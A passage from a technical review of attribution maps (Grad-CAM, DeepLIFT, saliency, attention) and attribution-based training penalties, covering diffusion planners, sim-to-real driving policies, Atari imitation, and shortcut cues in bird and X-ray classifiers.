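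This explanation fits the choice of methods better than the first, but it is an inference, because Lee and colleagues don't name the layer they used for Grad-CAM or list the number of levels for each task. Their code uses the attribution library Captum, and Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* separates methods that score a model's inputs from methods that score the neurons of a layer. Grad-CAM is the second kind, so using it requires choosing a layer. A layer before the first halving would have kept all 32 positions, or all 4, and avoided the problem.

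The choice between Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT is therefore partly a choice of layer. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, 2022) evaluated each method at several layers of image classifiers and found that some apparent differences in performance effectively vanished once the comparison was fair. If DeepLIFT is applied at the input and Grad-CAM at the deepest layer, any difference between them could come from the method or the layer. However, Grad-CAM produced much worse maps of photographs at shallow layers.

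### The one comparison on plans

Lee and colleagues compared the attribution methods only in the large maze. The first row gives the scores without the penalty.

| Map used for the penalty | Fixed goal | Random goals |
|---|---|---|
| None (RGG) | 135.4 ± 1.7 | 148.3 ± 1.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 143.9 ± 1.5 | 150.9 ± 1.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 143.8 ± 1.5 | 150.9 ± 1.3 |
| Gradient saliency | 142.7 ± 1.6 | 150.1 ± 1.3 |

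With a fixed goal, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT differ by 0.1 points. If the runs are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 2.1 points, so the data are compatible with a true difference of up to about 4 points in either direction, only about half of the 8.5 points that the penalty added. With random goals, the comparison is not very informative because the uncertainty of about 3.5 points is larger than the penalty's gain of 2.6.

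Gradient saliency did nearly as well, with a gain of 7.3 points for a fixed goal. Surprisingly, three very different maps are almost interchangeable. Perhaps all three mark the same steps of a maze plan as important. But the penalty may also just strengthen the guidance, however accurate the map is. A useful control, which Lee and colleagues don't report, would be to scramble the gap predictor's weights, compute the penalty from the scrambled copy's map, and leave the rest of the guidance alone. If the score stayed near 143, the gain would not come from the attribution.

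They also don't report Grad-CAM on any 32-step or 4-step plan, or DeepLIFT in block stacking. The rule that short plans need DeepLIFT is therefore untested, and the large maze results don't support the rule that long plans need Grad-CAM. Comparing results across tasks doesn't isolate the effect of plan length, because the walking and running tasks also have a different number of variables from the maze and use 20 denoising steps instead of 256.

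### Evidence from other sequences

Attribution maps for other time series are some help here, since those networks also read a table with one column per step. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) is the standard early benchmark. It uses 70 synthetic datasets, mostly tables of 50 variables over 50 steps, with the signal placed in known entries. It tests gradient saliency, DeepLIFT and eight other methods, but not Grad-CAM, on four kinds of network.

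The methods often found the right time steps but marked nearly every variable in those steps as important. The type of network mattered more than the method, and in many cases the scores were hardly better than random. This weakens the first argument for DeepLIFT on short plans, which is that it gives 23 scores per step where Grad-CAM gives one. The differences among those 23 scores may not be reliable.

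Diffuser's network may be especially prone to this. In the benchmark, maps from a network that convolved only along time, as Diffuser's does, failed to separate the variables within a step. Maps from an ordinary image network, given the same table as a picture, separated them much better. Ismail and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean time series should always be treated as images, since doing so can reduce accuracy.

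Their own remedy works with any attribution method. It masks each time step in turn and measures how much the whole map changes. It then does the same for each variable within the steps that matter, and multiplies the two results to get the final score. This substantially improved the maps. However, the first stage alone needs an extra map for every time step. A large-maze plan would need 384 extra maps at each denoising step, or 98,304 over the 256 denoising steps, while a 32-step plan with 20 denoising steps would need 640. The remedy is therefore far more practical for short plans, where Lee and colleagues wanted the finer detail.

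*TempShap* (2026), a forecasting paper, still cites the confusion of time and variables as a reason not to rely on saliency maps. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations*, which objects to flat lists of scores in general, argues that extensions designed for time series inherit the same fault.

#### Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT at three lengths

Pandey, Katariya and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods more directly in *A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution in Sequential Recommendation*, applying both to the same type of convolutional network. The network reads a user's history and predicts either whether they will watch a short video for at least 18 seconds or which film they will rate next.

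The faithfulness test used two copies of the network. The first produced the maps, and the second was trained with 5% of the steps blanked out at random so that it could handle gaps. The steps in each history were sorted into 20 groups by score, and the second network's predicted probability was recorded as each group was blanked in turn. If the map is faithful, blanking the highest-scoring group should lower the probability most, so the correlation between score and remaining probability should be close to −1. A correlation near 0 means the map is no better than chance.

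| | Videos, 100 steps | Films, 200 steps | Videos, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | −0.98 | −0.80 | −0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.97 | −0.95 | −0.91 |
| Grad-CAM | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.46 |
| Random scores | −0.07 | −0.01 | +0.06 |

DeepLIFT did well at every length. Grad-CAM was no better than random at 100 and 200 steps, and at 1,000 steps it tended to rank the steps in reverse, although that result varied a lot (standard deviation 0.29). This is evidence against using Grad-CAM for long plans if faithfulness is the aim. The network as described doesn't shorten the time axis, so a loss of time positions can't explain Grad-CAM's failure.

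This result should carry somewhat less weight for planners. DeepLIFT compared each history with a baseline of zeros, and the test blanked out steps by setting them to zero, so the test measured almost exactly what DeepLIFT estimates. Grad-CAM has no baseline. The network's convolutions also exclude later steps, so a score at one position can belong to a step up to six places earlier, and Grad-CAM doesn't correct for this. Diffuser's convolutions use both earlier and later steps, so its maps should not shift in the same way. Finally, the test measures what the second network relies on, while the map describes the first.

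DeepLIFT had a weakness too, because its maps were less stable than those of Integrated Gradients. When Pandey and colleagues blanked out up to a quarter of the steps and recomputed the maps, DeepLIFT's changed more, though no method they tested degraded by more than 25%. They left Grad-CAM out of this test because its maps were not faithful to begin with. Stability matters for a sampling-time penalty because it is computed from maps of half-finished, noisy plans.

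Length can have an irregular effect. The benchmark includes a method that weights a transformer's attention by its gradients, much as Grad-CAM weights channels. On one transformer, the correlation was −0.83 at 100 steps, −0.95 at 300, −0.37 at 500, −0.67 at 750 and −0.31 at 1,000. Pandey and colleagues attribute the decline to attention spreading more evenly over long histories, but with another transformer design the same method still reached −0.98 at 1,000 steps. A threshold found on one network, such as "use this method above 100 steps", may not hold for another.

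#### How to test the rule on plans

Real recordings rarely show which time steps drove a network's output. Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, adds that the results of tests that alter the input depend on how it is altered, and can differ systematically between classes. His software instead generates series with a signal planted in a known window and checks whether the map's high scores fall inside it. This assumes that the network uses the planted signal rather than some other clue.

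A similar test would suit the gap predictor. One could take sound plans of 4, 32, 128 and 384 steps, plant a fault at a known place (a jump through a wall, or an action that doesn't match the movement), confirm that the estimated gap rises, and see which map highlights the fault. The comparison has to allow for chance, because a map with the same score everywhere would have 25% of its total inside an 8-step fault in a 32-step plan, but only 2% in a 384-step plan. Faults of different widths would also be useful, because *TimeSliver* (2026) notes that the informative part of a time series is often spread over many steps. A coarse map may be good enough for a wide fault but miss a narrow one.

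### Picking a method for a new planner

A designer should first pass one plan through the network and count the positions in the layer that Grad-CAM would use. If there is only one, the smoothness penalty has no effect, and the designer can either use an earlier layer or switch to DeepLIFT. If there are only a few, the penalty works but can't distinguish a brief fault from a long one.

Short plans may not need the penalty at all. On the 4-step plans, DeepLIFT's penalty raised the score only from 90.8 to 91.2, with a standard error of 0.3 on each figure, so even if DeepLIFT is the right choice for short plans, it may add very little.

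For long plans, the maze scores give no reason to prefer either method, so the one that needs less compute is a sensible default if the map is used only to steer the sampler. Gradient saliency is also worth comparing, since it scored within about a point of the others. Anyone who switches methods should search for λ again, because the three methods produce attribution scores on different scales.

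If people will also read the map, faithfulness matters more, and DeepLIFT did better on the recommendation benchmark. On a network like Diffuser's, the designer should first check that DeepLIFT's contributions still sum to the difference between the network's output and its reference output.

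## Attribution penalties in training driving and control policies

A policy is a network that maps observations to actions, such as a camera image to a steering angle. In imitation learning, a policy learns to reproduce an expert's recorded actions, and it can do this well while relying on the wrong cues. *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani et al., 2025) gives the example of a car whose camera also films a brake light on the dashboard. The light is on in every recorded frame where the expert brakes, so a policy can match the recordings by braking whenever the light is on, without using the traffic lights. When this policy drives, the dashboard light comes on only after the car has started braking, so nothing prompts the policy to start braking.

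The dashboard light is a shortcut cue, an input that predicts the expert's action in the recordings without being a reason for it. Similarly, policies that learn by trial and error can come to depend on a background that looks the same in every training run.

A sampling-time penalty like the one on Diffuser's plans can't correct such a policy, but a training penalty might. Few of the studies below run the most direct test, which is to change or remove the cue and see whether the policy still acts sensibly.

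### DeepLIFT maps from a frozen teacher

In *XAI-Guided Fourier Domain Generalisation for Pure-Simulation Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used DeepLIFT to train a small robot car, the Duckiebot, entirely in simulation for use on a physical model road. The policy receives a cropped camera image and five navigation numbers, and sets the speeds of two wheels. It learns from a reward for moving along the lane, using soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate the reward they will bring.

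Simulated images look different from real ones, so a policy that depends on the simulator's colours or textures tends to fail on a real road. A common remedy, domain randomisation, varies the look of the simulation at random. Yao and colleagues trained one policy this way, froze it, and used it as the teacher of a new policy, the student. For each training image, they do the following:

1. Compute DeepLIFT maps of the teacher's two wheel commands. Add up the absolute contributions over the colours and wheels, and rescale them so that each pixel has a score A_T between 0 and 1.
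2. Make an altered copy of the image, I_F. A Fourier transform splits an image into wave patterns, each with a strength (amplitude) and a position (phase). Changing the amplitudes alters brightness, contrast and texture, while keeping the phases preserves most edges and shapes.
3. Blend the copy with the original image I, pixel by pixel: new image = I + (1 − A_T)(I_F − I).

A pixel with a teacher score of 0.9 therefore receives 10% of the change, and one with a score of 0.1 receives 90%. The student trains on the blended images.

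Up to this point, the map only affects the training data. Yao and colleagues also add two terms to the actor's loss that act on the student's own DeepLIFT map, A_S:

- outside loss = Σ(1 − A_T)A_S / Σ(1 − A_T)
- alignment loss = 1 − cos(A_T, A_S)

The sums run over pixels, and cos is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two maps have the same pattern. A third term keeps the student's action on the altered image close to the teacher's action on the original. All three terms apply only after the student earns a reasonable reward without them, and the critic's loss contains none of them.

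The two map terms are lowest for slightly different maps. Suppose the teacher scores two regions 1 and 0.5. If the student copies this map exactly, the alignment loss is 0 but the outside loss is 0.5. If the student instead scores them 1 and 0, the outside loss falls to 0 and the alignment loss rises only to about 0.11. The outside loss therefore favours a sharper map than the teacher's.

#### Results on the simulated and real roads

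Yao and colleagues trained all the policies on one simulated map and tested them on that map, two new simulated maps and two real ones. The table gives the average distance travelled over ten runs.

| | Plain SAC | Domain randomisation (teacher) | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, training map | 5.88 | 10.22 | 11.00 |
| Simulation, new map 1 | 10.95 | 10.54 | 11.39 |
| Simulation, new map 3 | 4.04 | 9.09 | 10.72 |
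| Real map 4 | 1.37 | 4.06 | 10.26 |
| Real map 5 | 0.77 | 2.91 | 9.63 |
| Real map 4, with obstacles | 1.42 | 2.77 | 9.95 |
| Real map 5, with obstacles | 0.98 | 2.85 | 9.77 |

The gain on the real roads is very large, but the student did not keep closer to the centre of the lane. Yao and colleagues suggest that the other policies often look more accurate because they drove cautiously or stopped early. That can't fully explain the result on new map 1, where plain SAC travelled almost as far as the student with an average deviation of 0.033, against the student's 0.080. If both completed the lap there, the student may have travelled farther only because it took a wider line.

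It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the attribution maps. The student differs from its teacher in the Fourier changes, the mask, the two map terms and the action term, and Yao and colleagues compare only the complete policies. Training one student with the Fourier changes but no mask, and another with the mask but no map terms, would separate these effects. The ten runs test only one trained policy per method, so they don't show how much results vary when training is repeated.

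Yao and colleagues compare the maps by eye. The student's high scores lie mostly on lane boundaries, road edges and obstacles, in both simulated and real images, while the teacher's are more scattered. The outside loss directly rewards a more concentrated map, so this difference is only weak evidence of what the student relies on.

Moving to a real road changes the colours, lighting, camera and physical response of the robot together. The student's success shows that it handles this combined change much better, but not that it has stopped relying on any particular cue. The method also can't detect a bad cue. If the teacher relied on a patch of background, that patch would score highly, the mask would preserve it, and both map terms would train the student to rely on it too. Yao and colleagues caution that a plausible map doesn't guarantee good control, and don't claim a general causal link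 between the two.

### Earlier penalties on control policies

#### Hiding the low-scoring pixels

Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, also started from SAC, but applied the attribution signal to the critic. The critic outputs Q(s, a), its estimate of the total reward that will follow if the policy takes action a on seeing image s. They map this number with guided backpropagation, a version of gradient saliency that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. They keep only the highest-scoring pixels, as a mask M of ones and zeros, and add to the critic's loss

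λ(Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a))²,

where s ⊙ M is the image with all other pixels set to zero. The critic is penalised if hiding those pixels changes its estimate, much as in the masking method that Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo used on classifiers.

A second task trains the image network to predict the mask from a copy of the image blended with an unrelated photograph. This requires the network to encode where the important pixels are despite the added photograph.

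The tests use five simulated tasks, such as making a figure walk or catching a ball in a cup. Training always shows the same background. The easier test replaces the background with video, and the harder test replaces the ground and shadows as well. Bertoin and colleagues also ran each part of the method separately, which gives these average scores:

| | Training scene | New background | New background and ground, no shadows |
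|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| With the masking loss | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| With mask prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| With both | 938 | 906 | 747 |

In the training scene, adding the masking loss to mask prediction made almost no difference (940 and 938). In the hardest test, it roughly doubled the score, from 375 to 747, while the best competing method in the study averaged 468. The benefit appears only when the irrelevant parts of the image change, which is better evidence of a change in what the policy relies on than a general rise in performance would be.

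The mask-prediction result is harder to interpret because that task also introduces unrelated photographs that plain SAC never receives. A control with random masks would help show whether the attribution scores matter or whether hiding any pixels has a similar effect.

The changed scenery differs somewhat from a shortcut cue like the dashboard light, because a fixed background gives no information about the right action. Removing shadows is closer to removing a cue, since they move with the body and so do give such information. However, the mask would keep a misleading object that had a high score from the start. Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes reasonably good initial maps.

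The maps became sharper, judging by the examples in the paper. The trained mask predictor can also output an estimated map with each action without an extra backward pass, so displaying a map while the policy runs takes little computation. However, the estimate is less direct evidence of what the critic uses than a map computed from the critic itself.

#### Making a fast map resemble a slow one

Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, instead wanted a policy to behave as before but produce a clearer gradient saliency map. Their method, DIGR, starts with a trained teacher policy and a different kind of saliency map. To make this map, they blur the area around each image location in turn and measure how much the teacher's action probabilities change. This is slow because it takes many passes through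 the network, but it comes close to directly measuring how much the teacher relies on each location.

They then train a new policy to minimise

(1/N) Σ_i 1[P_i ≤ c] · G_i + α · D_KL(π_teacher ‖ π_student).

P_i is the teacher's blur score at location i, and G_i is the student's gradient score there. Each is divided by the largest score in its map, so the student can't lower the penalty by scaling down all its gradient scores, as it could with total variation. The bracket is 1 where the blur score is at most c (0.1 in the main experiments) and 0 elsewhere, so the penalty suppresses gradients only where blurring hardly affected the teacher. The last term keeps the student's action probabilities close to the teacher's.

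Xing and colleagues tried this on a grid game in which a red agent must fetch a green object, on the Atari game Breakout, and on motorway driving in the CARLA simulator. The new policies performed about as well as their teachers in all three. For the grid game, they measured how much of each map fell on the agent and target, and how much on empty tiles:

| | Agent and target | Empty tiles | AUC |
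|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, gradient saliency | 56.0 | 278.1 | 0.840 |
| Teacher, Grad-CAM | 43.1 | 365.0 | 0.686 |
| Teacher, guided backpropagation | 82.8 | 35.7 | 0.993 |
| Teacher, blurring | 86.1 | 77.8 | 0.989 |
| Student, gradient saliency | 72.5 | 0.0 | 0.997 |

The AUC is the probability that a location on the agent or target scores higher than an empty one. The penalty clearly improved gradient saliency, but guided backpropagation, which is also fast, reached an AUC of 0.993 on the teacher without any retraining. Grad-CAM did worst of the methods in the study.

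Computation time matters more in driving. In CARLA, a blur map took 0.97 seconds to compute, while gradient saliency took 0.002 seconds. A new image arrives every 0.05 seconds, so about 19 more would arrive before the blur map was ready.

The grid-game measure leaves out walls and the two distracting objects because their importance to the policy is uncertain. It therefore can't detect whether a policy relies on the distractors, which are the most likely shortcut cues. Xing and colleagues also didn't test the policies with a cue removed. They did attack the images with small, deliberately chosen changes, and the new policies held up much better. Copying the teacher without the gradient penalty helped only slightly, so most of the improvement came from the penalty.

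Lower sensitivity to small changes is a real change in behaviour, but it is little evidence of whether the policy relies on shortcuts. DIGR would probably preserve a shortcut that the teacher uses, because cues the teacher relies on have high blur scores and so are not penalized, and the last term rewards the student for acting like the teacher.

The penalty can also suppress something important in the map. Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2023) varied the threshold c in Breakout in the journal version, *Achieving efficient interpretability of reinforcement learning via policy distillation*. The maps stayed similar up to 0.7, but at 0.9 the penalty covered the whole paddle, and the paddle became fainter in the map even though a player needs it.

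### Penalties on attention weights

Some driving networks are transformers, whose attention weights offer another kind of map. A transformer divides its input into pieces called tokens, such as patches of an image. An attention layer gives each token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and outputs the weighted sum of values computed from the tokens. The network computes these weights during its normal forward pass, so someone can read them without working backwards from the output.

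Attribution scores are meant to measure how much each input contributes to the final output. Attention weights are often displayed like an attribution map, but they are intermediate values in the calculation. Suppose two patches have values 0 and 10, and attention weights 0.9 and 0.1. The attention layer's output is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, so the first patch receives 90% of the attention but contributes nothing to the output. Later layers may also not use an attention layer's output, and in a deep network each token already contains information from other tokens.

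For training, attention weights have the practical advantage that a penalty on them needs no second derivatives.

#### Directing attention to road users

Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, trained a driving network called CIL++ by imitation in CARLA. It takes images from three cameras, the car's speed and a navigation command, and outputs steering and acceleration. They used the simulator's own labels to mark vehicles, pedestrians, traffic signs and lights, lane markings and road borders within a set distance. Their attention loss is

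Σ_j M_j log(M_j / A_j),

where M_j is the share of the marked area in patch j, and A_j is the average attention that the last attention layer gives to that patch. Both add up to 1 over all patches, so the loss is smallest when the attention follows the marks exactly. The network needs no marks once training is over.

With 14 hours of recordings, the network completed 41% of routes in a new town and new weather without the loss, and 79% with it. When Porres and colleagues added realistic errors to the marks, it completed 71%. An alternative that used a second network to black out unmarked parts of the image reached 66%. The loss helped most when data were scarce. With four hours of recordings, it raised success from 16% to 65%, but with 55 hours, in a harder setting, only from 70% to 73%. In that setting the car also broke fewer rules, and its overall driving score rose from 36 to 58.

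Some of these gains may come from the extra information in the marks rather than from redirected attention. The marks give the locations of cars and pedestrians, which the plain version has to learn from the expert's actions, and extra labels often help when data are scarce.

The attention maps in the paper's examples became much easier to read, and the marked objects stand out. The loss trains the network to produce this effect, and to give attention in proportion to marked area, so a parked car should get the same weight as a pedestrian in the road who fills the same area. The map can then show which objects are present without showing which one made the car brake. In one example, the plain network also brakes correctly for a pedestrian, although Porres and colleagues find its attention map impossible to interpret.

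The experiments test the policy in a new town and new weather, but they don't remove or alter a specific cue. The loss wouldn't rule out a shortcut, because it applies to the last of four attention layers, where a marked patch can already contain information from an unmarked one.

#### Spreading out the feature maps

Mirzaie and Rosenhahn (2025), in *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, penalised a convolutional network's feature maps without weighting them by gradients, as Grad-CAM would. The loss is lower when channels are active in different parts of the image. Training with this loss raised the driving score on one CARLA benchmark from 53.1 to 61.9, although the car ran more stop signs.

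Mirzaie and Rosenhahn checked the maps against the locations of pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles and traffic lights. In one town, the share of these objects' area that the map highlighted rose from 9% to 30%, but the share of the highlighted area that fell on the objects stayed at about 2%. Both figures are averages, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the map covers more of the important objects mainly because it highlights a larger area overall. They also report that better maps correlate with fewer infractions, though both are effects of the same training.

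### Adding a cue and taking one away

Banayeeanzade and colleagues ran the clearest cue test. They recorded people playing 15 Atari games and tracked where the players looked. From the gaze positions they built a mask g for each image, and trained a policy by imitation with an added loss

λ · mean((φ − g)²).

Here φ maps how active the last convolutional layer is at each position. The method averages the absolute values of the channels, converts the averages into positive shares that add up to 1, and stretches the result to the size of the image. Like attention weights, φ comes from the forward pass and doesn't show whether later layers use the activity.

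A second version of the experiment displayed the player's previous action in the image. Players tend to repeat actions, so a policy can imitate the recordings quite well by copying the displayed action. Players had no reason to look at the display, so the gaze loss should discourage activity at that spot.

Averaged over the 15 games, the display lowered the score of ordinary imitation by about 30% and the score of the policy trained with the gaze loss by about 22%, so the gaze loss reduced the drop by roughly a quarter. In Q*bert, ordinary imitation fell from 8,646 to 3,597, and the gaze-trained policy fell from 9,306 to 5,840. In two games, Phoenix and Up'n Down, the gaze-trained policy lost a larger share of its score than ordinary imitation did.

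The loss raised scores by 27% in the games that display the cue, but it also raised them by an average of 13% without the cue, so the 27% gain reflects both a general benefit and resistance to the shortcut. In CARLA, the driving score improved by about 8% on both familiar and new routes. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also describe the activity maps as more interpretable, based on two driving scenes.

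*AutoFocus-IL* (2025) describes a similar driving set-up, in which icons linked to the expert's action appear over each camera image. The icons don't affect the car's movement or the expert's choices, so a policy that relies on them has learned a shortcut.

#### Cues in the car's own motion

Some shortcuts don't correspond to any region of an image. An expert who is accelerating now will probably still be accelerating a moment later, so a policy can imitate well by continuing whatever the car is already doing. Banayeeanzade and colleagues say their gaze loss isn't designed for this problem.

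*CAR Planner* (2026) addresses one form of it, in a transformer that plans a car's path from the positions of other vehicles, a map and six numbers about the car itself: two coordinates, heading, speed, acceleration and steering angle. An attention layer combines the six numbers, and its weights can pile up on one or two of them. The training method measures this concentration as

d = (1/6) Σ_i |a_i − 1/6|,

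where a_i is the weight on number i. It is 0 when the weights are equal and about 0.28 when a single number gets all the attention. Training adds a penalty whenever the average of d over a batch exceeds 0.12, and raises the strength of the penalty while the excess lasts. The limit is fairly loose, since at d = 0.12 one number can still have 53% of the attention.

On the hard scenarios of nuPlan, a planning benchmark built on recorded driving, the planner with limited attention weights scored 66.1 when the other cars reacted to it. The same network without the limit scored 53.1, and PlanTF, a version that randomly hides some of the six numbers during training, scored 59.8. On randomly chosen scenarios, PlanTF scored slightly higher, 79.4 against 78.3. The evidence about attention comes from one scenario for each planner. PlanTF's weights concentrated on acceleration before a crash, while the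 limited weights stayed spread out.

The study also compares the planners with five of the six numbers. The table shows how many points each lost:

| | No limit | PlanTF | CAR Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scenarios, other cars don't react | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Random scenarios, other cars react | 0.8 | 6.6 | 0.3 |
| Hard scenarios, other cars don't react | 1.4 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Hard scenarios, other cars react | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

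The limited planner lost the least in three of the four tests and the most in the other. Most of the differences are only a point or two, and the paper gives no measure of random variation. It also doesn't name the missing number or state whether the planners were retrained without it. If they were, a small loss would show that the number isn't needed for good planning, but the original planner could still have relied on it.

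## Whether a penalised model relies on different inputs

Most of the driving and control studies measured performance in new surroundings and left the suspected cue alone. This makes it hard to separate three claims about a penalised model:

- Its attribution map changed. Computing the map with and without the penalty settles this.
- Its reliance changed. To test this, someone has to alter one thing in the input, such as the background of a photograph, and compare how far the outputs of the two models move.
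- It generalises better. This requires test data in which the cue no longer goes with the right answer.

None of these implies the next. A model can swap one misleading cue for another and generalise no better. It can also generalise better because the penalty made it less sensitive to all its inputs, without shifting its reliance from bad inputs to good ones.

### Two copies of one cue

A plan records the ball's speed directly in the velocity row and indirectly as the change in position from one step to the next. Suppose that a network estimates infeasibility as y = 2v + 2d, where v is the velocity entry and d is the change in position, and that v = d in every training plan.

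If training also penalises the square of v's weight, it can bring that penalty to zero by moving all the weight to d. This doesn't raise the task loss, because any two weights that add up to 4 give the same outputs on the training plans.

| | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on v and d | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| Contributions at v = d = 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 4 |
| Output at v = d = 1 | 4 | 4 |
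| Output at v = d = 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Output at v = 2, d = 1 | 6 | 4 |

The map is accurate in both columns, and the last row shows that the new network does not use the velocity entry. But doubling the ball's speed still doubles the estimate. If speed is a misleading cue, the network makes the same mistakes as before on every plan where the two copies agree.

A better penalty would act on the cue as a whole. A real change in speed moves v and d together, so its effect on the output is the sum of the two weights. A penalty on the square of that sum stays at 16 however the sum is split between the weights. Training can lower this penalty only by making the output depend less on speed, which will raise the task loss unless some other input predicts the target equally well.

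### Better maps without better generalisation

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, expected the three claims to go together. They first trained a network to tell drawings with one cross from drawings with two. In the training images, a small box appeared in the bottom left or right corner depending on the answer, and they swapped the corners for testing. An ordinary network learned to use the box and got the test images wrong. Penalising gradients outside the crosses moved the saliency maps away from the box and improved the test results, although training was unstable.

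As a control, Viviano and colleagues trained a network on drawings in which they had shuffled all the pixels outside the crosses, so it had no usable box to learn from. The network did well on the normal test drawings, but its maps still highlighted the box.

They then built two tasks from real chest X-rays. In one, the network had to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two hospitals, and 90% of the sick patients in the training set came from one of them. In the other, it had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the sick patients in the training set were X-rayed from the same direction. The test sets reversed these patterns. The table gives the AUC (the probability that a sick patient's image scores higher than a healthy one's) and the overlap between the highest-scoring pixels and the region that should matter (the area they share divided by the total area they cover).

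| | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Penalty of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask, another gradient penalty | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Matching activations | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Training on shuffled surroundings | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

"Matching activations" penalises the difference between the network's internal values for an image and for a copy with shuffled surroundings. On pneumonia, it produced the best result, although its map was slightly worse than the one from ordinary training. GradMask produced the best map, but its AUC was no better than chance.

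GradMask raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.49, which is a large change in behaviour even though 0.49 is about chance. The AUC of 0.20 means that the ordinary network was using the direction of the X-ray in a way that led to wrong answers. With GradMask, the network probably lost much of this shortcut without learning to recognise the disease. The inputs a model relies on can therefore change considerably before the model becomes useful.

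When Viviano and colleagues removed the correlation with the hospital, GradMask still raised the overlap on the heart task from 0.48 to 0.55. The AUC hardly changed (0.93 to 0.94), which isn't surprising because there was no shortcut to correct. But someone who looked only at the maps would have reported an improvement.

The overlap measures how well a map agrees with an expert's region, not how faithful it is to the model. Viviano and colleagues also made maps by blanking out parts of each image and recording the change in output. The mismatch on pneumonia remained, so unreliable gradients aren't its only cause. Their explanation is that misleading features can lie inside the marked region. A change in the direction of the X-ray alters how both the lungs and the shoulders look, so a penalty that applies only outside the lungs leaves the cue available inside them. They caution that they used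 small datasets with large, artificial shifts.

### A penalty on the background of bird photographs

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had a much clearer success in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, a study from the interpretability company Goodfire. They used Waterbirds, a standard test in which a classifier must tell land birds from water birds. In their version, every land bird in the 2,066 training photographs appears on land and every water bird on water, so the background predicts the label as well as the bird does.

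Instead of marking pixels, they penalised a direction in the network's internal values. An image network called DINOv2 turns each photograph into a list z of 384 numbers, from which further layers compute a score s. To find the direction that stands for the background, they took 64 birds, pasted each onto both a land and a water background, and averaged the difference in z. Call this direction v, scaled to length 1. The simplest version of their penalty is

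λ · average of (∇s(z) · v)²,

which is the squared slope of the score along the background direction. Another version multiplies the slope by z's own component along v, like gradient times input.

The test set contained 256 new birds, each shown on both backgrounds. The accuracies below are for the worst of the four combinations of bird type and background. A classifier that used only the background would score 0%. Ordinary training reached 51.6%, so that network used both the bird and the background. The penalties raised accuracy to between 93% and 97.7%, about as high as training on balanced data did. Because the same birds appear on both backgrounds, this is close to a direct test of whether the classifier relies on the background. It also measures generalisation to combinations missing from the training set.

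For images of water birds over land, the Grad-CAM maps spread over the background before training with the gradient-times-input penalty and concentrated on the bird afterwards. The penalty did not use Grad-CAM, so this is better evidence than a change in gradient-times-input itself, but it comes from a few example images.

In a further experiment, Fel and colleagues masked parts of photographs to check which parts the score depended on. For each of four classes, they trained two versions of the final layers to rely on different parts of the same scene. With chainsaws, covering the wood lowered the "wood" version's score by about 75%, while covering the saw barely changed it. Covering the saw lowered the "saw" version's score by about 63%. With churches, covering the building lowered the "building" version's score by about 31%, and covering the trees lowered the "trees" version's score by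 about 71%. They also covered areas of equal size elsewhere in each picture to check that the drops didn't come just from hiding part of it. This is direct evidence that a training penalty can change which inputs a model relies on, but the method works equally well whether or not the target is sensible.

#### Which direction to penalise

The choice of direction mattered more than the choice of attribution method. If s is a linear function of fixed values z, with weights w, all seven penalties that Fel and colleagues compared equal a positive constant times (w · v)², so they have the same effect on the weights once λ is adjusted for the constant. With DINOv2's weights fixed, all seven raised worst-group accuracy above 94%, even when the layers after it were nonlinear.

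Penalising the direction that best detects the background, another option for v, can leave the score dependent on the background. Suppose z has two entries, z₁ = b + n and z₂ = n, where b is the background and n is something else about the picture. The difference z₁ − z₂ equals b, so the detector's direction is (1, −1). The score s = z₁ + z₂ has zero slope along (1, −1), so the penalty is zero, yet s = b + 2n still rises by 1 whenever b does. Changing the background moves z along (1, 0), so the penalty has to use that direction. In one comparison, worst-group accuracy was about 90% with the averaged difference as v and about 80% with a trained detector's direction.

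When the whole network is trainable, it can satisfy a penalty on a fixed direction by encoding the information about the background elsewhere, so Fel and colleagues recomputed the direction during training.

#### A medical shortcut

They also tried the method on chest X-rays of collapsed lungs. Doctors usually treat the condition with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray, so a classifier can learn to recognise the treatment instead of the disease. In a training set where every sick patient had a drain and no healthy one did, ordinary training scored 33.3% in the worst group. Balanced training data scored 56.0%, and the penalties closed most of the gap between the two. When a language model picked out suspicious features from examples of what activated them, without anyone naming the drain, the penalties sometimes did better than balanced data.

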